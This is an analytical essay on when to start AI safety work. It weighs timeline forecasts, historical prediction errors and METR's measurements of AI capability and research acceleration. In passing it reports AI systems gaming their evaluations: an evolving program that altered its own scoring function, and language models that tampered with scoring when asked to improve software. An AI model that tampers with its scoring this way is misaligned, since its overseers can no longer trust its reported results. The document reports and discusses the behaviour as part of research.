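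All these stories make the decision too easy, because the asteroid and the aliens are definitely coming and everybody knows roughly when. Superintelligence is more like an asteroid with perhaps a one in five chance of hitting the Earth sometime between 2030 and 2100. People would still want to prepare, but they would disagree about how much to spend, and some would reasonably ask for better telescopes first.

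The distance of a danger can be a good reason to leave it for later, though Harris calls any such appeal "a total non sequitur" because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk by someone who works in the field, concedes that AI safety would not be worth working on now if AI were 500 years away and another dangerous technology were 20 years away. A participant in *SSC discussion*, a LessWrong thread, similarly allows that someone who sees less than a 1% chance of superintelligent machines before the year 3000 may not want to worry yet. So if Ng was right that the danger is hundreds or thousands of years off, he was probably right to leave it alone. And if nobody knows how long preparation takes, it might take only three years. But Harris only has to show a reasonable chance that it will take long and a reasonable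 chance that the machines will come soon.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The latest safe time to start is the arrival date minus the lead time, but nobody knows either number.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives in 5 years, a 40% chance that it takes 15, and a 40% chance that it takes 40. Suppose also that preparation is equally likely to take 3, 10 or 25 years, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

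| Arrival | Probability | Chance of being ready if work starts now | Chance of being ready if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 20% | 1/3 | 0 |
| In 15 years | 40% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| In 40 years | 40% | 1 | 1 |

Starting preparations now gives a 73% chance of being ready in time (0.2 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1). Starting in ten years gives 53%. Waiting lowers that chance by 20 percentage points, even though there is an 80% chance that superintelligent AI will not arrive during those ten years.

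The whole loss comes from the two earlier dates. Someone certain that the machines were 40 years away could wait ten years without losing anything. So this argument for starting now works only if forecasts can't rule out an early arrival.

A sceptic might prefer to wait for a warning instead of a fixed number of years. If a clear sign always came 25 years before the machines, or immediately if they were less than 25 years away, people who waited for it would still be ready 73% of the time, so they would lose nothing by waiting. With ten years' warning they would be ready 60% of the time, and with five years' warning, 33%. Ng's colonists can wait because a crowded colony gives them more warning than they need.

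The calculation so far counts a year of work today as equal to a year of work later. If work in the first ten years is only half as productive, those ten years count as five. Starting now then gives a 67% chance of being ready, compared with 53% for waiting. If early work is worthless, starting now also gives 53%.

The 67% is fragile because, with 15 years to go, the early and late work add up to exactly the ten years that one of the lead times requires. If early work were even slightly less than half as productive, starting now would have no advantage. This abrupt change happens because the example allows only three lead times. If the lead time were instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25 years, and the machines were 15 years away, starting now would give a 60% chance of being ready with fully productive early work and 24% if early work were a tenth as productive, compared with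 20% for waiting ten years. The advantage of starting now would then shrink gradually as early work became less useful.

The best argument for waiting is therefore that early work doesn't help much, which can be true even if the machines are fairly close. The calculation also leaves out what else people could do with their time. A slightly better chance of avoiding a catastrophe may justify a lot of work, but not if the same people could achieve more by doing something else first.

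### Whether early work can aim at the right problem

Ng thought that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms" from those of 2015. If so, safety methods developed for 2015 systems might not work on human-level AI. He had a point, since Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until 2017. Nobody could have tested a safety method on one when Ng gave his interview.

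In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord made a more careful version of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He called the difficulty of seeing a distant danger clearly "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have made it safe anyway. In any of these cases, she would have done more good by waiting until she knew more.

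Ord still thought some kinds of work were worth doing early. Finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction is more useful early on. So is training, because people have longer to use what they learn. An hour spent recruiting early on might produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart. Money, influence and skilled people are also useful whatever the problem turns out to be.

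If the alien message gives only an arrival date, a missile designed this year may be useless against whatever turns up. But a better telescope, more trained astronomers or an agreement between governments would probably still help.

Some research also has to happen in order. Ord compares it to a skyscraper, where nobody can build the tenth floor before the ninth. If making AI safe takes 100 researcher-years and the work divides easily, four people need 25 years and 100 people need one. But if the work has ten steps that each take a year and depend on the one before, no number of people can finish in under ten years. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early. So a sceptic can hope that a large effort later will make up for a slow start, if most of the work can be done in parallel.

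Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growing the movement or setting its direction might be worth ten times as much. If both figures compare early work with later research, an hour of recruiting would have been worth more than a hundred hours of early technical work. These figures are guesses, and Ord allowed that some early research may be necessary to learn whether a risk is real, and that a movement that never produces research will find it hard to attract researchers.

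He also assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. If the machines came much sooner, there would be no time left for the postponed work, so some direct research is useful as insurance. He recommended the emphasis on recruitment and direction only for "the next decade", which ended in 2024, so by his own schedule the balance should already have moved towards direct research.

The blogger Scott Alexander was more favourable to early research in his 2015 essay *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, the subject of the LessWrong thread. His readers had compared AI safety to computer hacking, saying that if Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have recommended keeping punch cards in a locked box. Alexander answered that some problems affect very broad classes of minds, so people can study them before anyone knows how the machines will be built. For example,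 any system that learns from rewards may find a way to get the reward without doing the task.

Evidence from Turing's time supports both sides. In 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote a classified report proving that one kind of cipher is unbreakable if people use it correctly. His proof is still valid because it doesn't depend on the machinery. But it doesn't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website, which nobody in 1945 could have planned for. Early work is most likely to last when it is about something any later system must share with earlier ones.

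Alexander also gave reasons not to leave the work to future researchers who will know more. Tests on weak systems may be misleading if stronger ones behave differently, and an intelligence explosion might leave little time between the first human-level machine and the first superintelligence. Philosophical problems can also take a long time to solve. He noted that after 345 years, people still had no general solution to Pascal's Wager, an argument in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

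But even Alexander thought there was only about a 50% chance that useful research was already possible. If early work is equally likely to be fully productive or worthless, the calculation with three lead times gives a 63% chance of success for starting now and 53% for waiting. So someone can share much of Ng's doubt about early research and still want somebody to try it.

### What early safety research achieved

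In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, which included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. From about 900 of these choices the system learned to predict their preferences, then practised until its movements scored well by those predictions. In 2022 OpenAI used the same basic method to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. This is clearly a case of safety research carrying over to a kind of system the team was not studying. But the research came only about five years before that use and involved experiments on real neural networks, so it is weaker evidence for the value of theoretical work done decades ahead.

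Some of the early theory also proved relevant. Alexander's essay described a program that was supposed to evolve better code but instead changed the function that scored it. In 2025 the testing organisation METR reported that leading language models, when asked to improve software, sometimes tampered with the scoring instead. Because researchers knew about the problem in advance, they knew what to look for, but they still had no reliable way to fix it.

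Other expectations were less accurate. Alexander thought engineers would have to program a machine from the ground up to want to do what people mean, and not just what they say. Language models have instead learned much of what people mean from ordinary text. A chatbot asked how to end world hunger doesn't suggest killing the hungry. This removes only part of the problem, because a system could understand what people want and still do something else. Companies also don't seem to have needed a solution to Pascal's Wager to train useful models.

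Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a larger mismatch. Yudkowsky expected that developers would have to design a system to be safe from the start. He knew of no technique for making a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" friendly, and thought it too optimistic to count on finding one. Companies now do something quite similar when they train a large network on text, without understanding most of what happens inside it, and then teach it to behave. Yudkowsky could reply that this makes a system helpful without making it safe, and the break-ins of 2026 support him. But research that assumed developers would design every part of the system prepared for a different kind of project.

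Part of Russell's own programme carried over. *Book Review*, an essay about *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains his proposal that a machine should treat instructions as evidence about what a person wants. A machine told to make paperclips would probably conclude that its owner wants it to use the metal rod on the table. If it saw some chance that she wanted the whole world turned into paperclips, it would ask her before doing anything drastic.

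The machine has to start with some assumptions about what people might want, and Russell had no working example of how to supply them. Suppose it learns that its owner values a paperclip at 80 cents, when she values one at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If its assumptions rule out that possibility, no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth. But a machine that allows for every possibility learns only that she valued a paperclip at 80 cents at 12:08 one January morning in her bedroom.

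Chatbot training uses the easiest part of this idea to apply, learning from people's choices. The company then usually trains the model to score as highly as it can on the estimated preferences. This treats an uncertain estimate as the goal, which is the mistake Russell wanted to avoid.

These examples suggest that work done before 2015 was useful, but much less useful than the same effort would have been later. The gap should be smaller now that researchers can experiment on systems that already do much of what people do. But anyone who thinks, like the commenter on Newport's post, that superintelligence will come from a design nobody has invented yet would still expect a large gap.

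## What forecasts of the date are worth

People who say it is too early to worry about superintelligence often cite experts who think it is a long way off. The strength of this argument depends on what those experts said and how accurate past AI forecasts have been.

### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know when senior researchers expected superintelligence. In March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his one question to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) answered:

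| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review and concluded, in the headline, that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reached that conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

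Stuart Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which points out that the survey included no question about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom also states in his book that his argument doesn't require a breakthrough to be close, and he thought the experts he surveyed gave too little weight to late dates.

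Other worried people held similar views. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), republished by the World Economic Forum, said human-level AI would probably arrive later than AI scientists tend to expect. It argued for starting work anyway because the work would probably take several decades.

Dafoe and Russell are clearly right on the main point, since "more than 25 years" is an answer about timing and doesn't mean "no threat". They overreach when they say that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, because a fellow who expects it after 2041 may still think people could prevent it. "More than 25 years" also covers both 30 years and 3,000, a difference that matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to wait. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had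 compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that claims about risk should rest on data, but didn't explain how a question about dates could measure risk.

Nobody had built a superintelligence by March 2026, ten years after the fellows were polled, so they have been right so far. Opinion may have shifted since they answered. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and only 12.7% put superintelligence more than 25 years away, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But these were different people answering a different question, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9% said superintelligence already exists, which suggests that some respondents had something much weaker in mind than Bostrom did.

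### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Few people knew the field better, and he was badly wrong. Good's forecast from the same year also failed, though he called it only "more probable than not", which allowed for a nearly even chance of being wrong.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and this held for old and new predictions alike. If forecasters in 1970 and 2010 had been tracking the same event, the later group should have expected a wait 40 years shorter. A constant wait of about 20 years suggests that people were picking dates that felt right, near enough to be interesting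 but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

People also cite the paper for a second finding, that experts' predictions looked no different from amateurs'. Katja Grace later discovered that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether they were an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So the paper gives good reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't show that knowing about AI is useless for predicting it.

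### Forecasts that came too late

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. In a 2022 tournament, a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. Though broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, Williams (2026) uses this in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as evidence that the enthusiasts have forecast AI's abilities better than their critics.

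One miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. The miss is still evidence about whom to trust, since someone who had put the chance at 20% gave the actual outcome nearly nine times as much probability and deserves correspondingly more credit. A few more results like that would settle whom to trust, at least for forecasts of mathematical ability.

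Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the testing organisation METR, had a similar experience much faster. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The measurement that changed her mind had a wide margin of error, from about 5 to 66 hours, so her second forecast may be hard to check.

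The best-known success on the other side is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026, written before he joined OpenAI. *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, praises it highly but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and a machine that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that hadn't appeared. Alexander volunteered on Kokotajlo's next project, so he isn't a neutral judge, though Williams also thinks the scenario held up well. But hundreds of people were making forecasts in 2021, so some forecasts were bound to look good by now.

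### The forecasts in 2026

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. Its main question is when the world will have high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Respondents in 2016 gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061, which was 45 years away. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023, and then 2042, 18 years away, in a survey from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

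The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger system. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecast of 10 November from the AI Futures Project, a small group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.

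| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2061 (asked in 2016), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weaker system (July 2026) | One program that passes a conversation test, does school mathematics and language puzzles, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
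| Metaculus, stronger system (July 2026) | One system that passes a harder conversation test, answers exam questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI research | AI researchers so good that a company would sooner lose all its human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, all tasks | AI better than top human experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

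Only the last row comes close to superintelligence. A company could have AI that made its human researchers unnecessary and still not have a machine that could negotiate a treaty. Some of the 22-year gap between the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates may therefore reflect different targets rather than different views about progress.

The 2050 date also assumes that the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The experts' median probability for that was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and the year with even odds is later.

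A small change of wording can move a forecast by half a century. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the 50% year was 2042 when respondents were asked when machines could do every task, but 2098 when others were asked about every occupation. This gap makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes an earlier version of the gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the 2016 occupation question asked only whether machines "could be built" to do the work, and the gap was already more than 70 years. A better explanation is that most respondents had no firm date in mind, so their answers depended on the wording.

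It isn't obvious whose opinion to ask for, either. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to its latest survey, and about one in ten replied. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from. Researchers' forecasts seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also chose to work at these companies, and many will get rich if the optimistic forecasts are right.

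Forecasting specialists also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. The Olympiad result may be a reason to lean towards the experts, but both groups took the possibility seriously.

### Why the dates moved

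The largest jump in the AI Impacts series, from 2059 to 2047, came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters can reasonably change their minds after a surprise like that, but a forecast that moves 12 years in little more than a year can't have contained much information. The dates have also moved earlier each time, and if forecasters could see that coming, they should have moved their dates further at once.

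In 2025, some forecasters moved their dates later instead. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said many people had done so over the past year because they realised how uneven AI's performance was. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a January 2026 story about Kokotajlo, quotes him. Kokotajlo's group had published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and the story reports that the group now expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

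The press made this look like a bigger retreat than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) traced the gradual change in their estimates. Even when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such AI to arrive, but that it would probably arrive later.

The group's dates then moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures Project said its dates had moved only slightly earlier. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by then had been less than 4%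 even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

If METR is right, the model's forecast was too cautious, and it makes sense for the group to bring its dates forward. But a model whose forecast has just missed by so much is a poor basis for a confident new date, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they couldn't firmly establish why it had failed. METR's own range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how much of the estimate to believe.

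The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is also very worried, thinks that people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and complains that anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their forecast months earlier. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts of an early date rely on test results that overstate what AI can do in real work.

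For someone deciding whether preparation can wait, the chance of an early arrival matters more than the median date. A forecast with a median of 2050 could put the chance of arrival by 2032 at 2% or at 20%, and those could justify very different amounts of work. None of the dates in the table rules out an early arrival.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that anyone waiting for experts to agree that AGI is close will wait forever. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. People in a group look to see whether the others are alarmed, while the others are doing the same.

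A fire alarm solves this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. When it rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks there will be plenty of signs that advanced AI is coming but no equivalent of the alarm, because every sign will be open to argument. A machine's victory at chess, for instance, turned out to show mostly that chess was easier to automate than people had thought.

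In his historical cases, experts called a breakthrough distant or impossible when it was close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, called energy from atoms "moonshine". Dafoe and Russell add that Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

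Yudkowsky gives two reasons why such mistakes are so common. Breakthroughs depend on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else tends to overestimate how much is left to discover. Researchers also judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with their current tools. When he asked on Twitter how long it takes until one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could once do with neural networks, the most common answer was five years.

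He also doubts that most confident forecasts come from any model of progress. At a conference where famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that programs wouldn't score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached about 90% in 2019, around the time the two years ran out. That forecast was quite good, but it was much more modest than a forecast of what machines won't do for decades.

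### What the stories can prove

The historical cases are a biased sample, because people remember the denials that turned out to be wrong and tend to forget the many experts who called something distant and were right. It would be just as easy to collect cases in which experts expected an advance too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and Simon's forecast is another example. His forecast is also a problem for the claim about the best-informed people, because he was one of them.

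The cases are also less striking in detail. Wright was discouraged after a bad season with his gliders, and may have been expressing a mood more than a forecast. Szilard had only an idea in 1933, without knowing of an element that would sustain the reaction, and the first reactor ran nine years later. Fermi's forecast wasn't foolish, because it allowed a 10% chance that he was wrong. When he called a chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that he meant 10%, his colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Rabi's answer is a better argument for preparing early than Fermi's mistake.

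Yudkowsky grants that people who said a breakthrough was fifty years away were sometimes right, but argues that they would have said much the same thing if it had been near. He doesn't claim that such forecasts mean a breakthrough is near. If he is right, hearing an expert make one should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligent AI is close, and experts call it distant 95% of the time when it is distant and 80% of the time when it is close. Hearing an expert call it distant lowers the chance to about 8.6%. If experts call it distant only 30% of the time when it is close, the chance falls to 3.4%, and the forecast is quite reassuring.

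So the argument depends on how often experts miss an imminent breakthrough, which we can't learn from a handful of memorable misses. The stories show that confident denials can be wrong, even when they come from people doing the work themselves, but not that they usually are, and they give no reason to think that superintelligence is near.

Yudkowsky predicted that the evidence would be open to argument, and in late 2026 it is, since METR, Mowshowitz and Naam draw different conclusions from much the same developments. His prediction about how people would behave has fared less well. He expected people to feel foolish talking about imminent AGI until very near the end, but by 2026 even heads of AI companies were openly calling for a slowdown. Unless the end is very near, people have been more willing to talk about the danger than he expected.

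## What measurements of current systems say about the date

Forecasters disagree about the date partly because they disagree about how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving. Researchers have tried to measure both. The best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

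METR tests models on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score. The original collection included tasks that take a person about a second and problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then has a model try each one. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

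The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the 16-hour tasks and 80% of the 4-hour ones, which is close to what METR found for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The 16 hours refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. The model may take twenty minutes to finish a job that takes a person two days.

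Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart using it doesn't address reliability. On the curve above, the same model would reach 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. These shorter horizons matter a great deal to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but they matter less for the trend, because if the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does.

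Forecasters mostly use the trend in time horizons. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), puts the doubling time on checkable tasks at about 3.6 months.

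If a model had a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month a year later and a working year in just over two years. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take about four years to reach a working year. Even then, the model would complete only half of the year-long tasks of the kind METR tests, which is well short of being far better than people at nearly everything.

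The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) said in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people it timed were a small and biased sample. If METR overestimates the length of every task by the same factor, the horizons are too long but the doubling time is still right. If it overestimates the longest tasks by a larger factor, progress will look faster than it is.

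### Tasks that need judgment

A task that a computer can score is usually tidier than real work. METR says so, and Witkin quotes its list of differences. METR's original tasks involved no other agents, rarely required a model to be careful with limited resources, and rarely penalized a single mistake. Companies can also train models directly on checkable tasks by rewarding correct answers, so we should expect the fastest progress on these tasks.

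The November update therefore includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

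Building a superintelligence doesn't require a machine that can grade philosophy essays, but designing good tests is part of AI research, because a company needs them to tell whether its new model is better than the old one. If machines write the code but people still have to work out what is worth testing, people will limit how fast the research goes.

But the result doesn't show how far the models are from designing a useful test, because when every attempt fails, one that nearly worked gets the same mark as a hopeless one. Also, METR tested publicly available models, and the companies have better ones they haven't released.

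### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic let METR study some of those unreleased models and examine the company's internal data. METR saw test scores, records of training and computing power, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

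METR's estimate that the pace has doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times) applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main evidence that METR could publish, which comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many tests into a single score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

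METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but called that figure very uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help.

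The staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was right to give these answers very little weight, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

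Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

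The best objection to the published evidence comes from Toby Ord, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes it. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR didn't rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in the published version. He may be right, but then outsiders can examine only the weaker part of the case, which makes the conclusion harder to assess.

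Another objection is that Anthropic may only have been catching up with its rivals, since its speed-up looks smaller when compared with them than with its own past. METR accepts that this is possible. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after checking it against public data.

### Why Anthropic had found less

Anthropic had promised to tighten its security by the time AI sped up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2". In September the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave the speed-up as a factor of 1.5 or more, and the company still saw no sustained doubling. The report on Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7.

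METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and they scored better than the earlier trend predicted. 80,000 Hours reports that METR got 1.97 when it used Anthropic's private numbers. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic said in a filing for its public share offering that it had now crossed its line, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

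Anthropic and METR disagreed less than the headlines suggest, because all these estimates, from 1.5 to 1.97, fall within METR's confidence interval for its own estimate. The measurement is too rough to show in which month the company crossed a threshold of exactly 2, and a company that wants its security ready in time would do better to start before the estimate reaches 2.

### How the models do in real research

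Tests can overstate what models do at work, so OpenAI's figures on the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents are useful. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

Success rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored a training run, 35% when they launched one, and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). If researchers learn what the agents do well and assign only those tasks, the success rate will rise even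 if the agents stay the same.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of the people working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured.

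In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such figures to measure the gap between tests and real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A common method of predicting METR's horizon from a model's test scores gives task lengths 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google.

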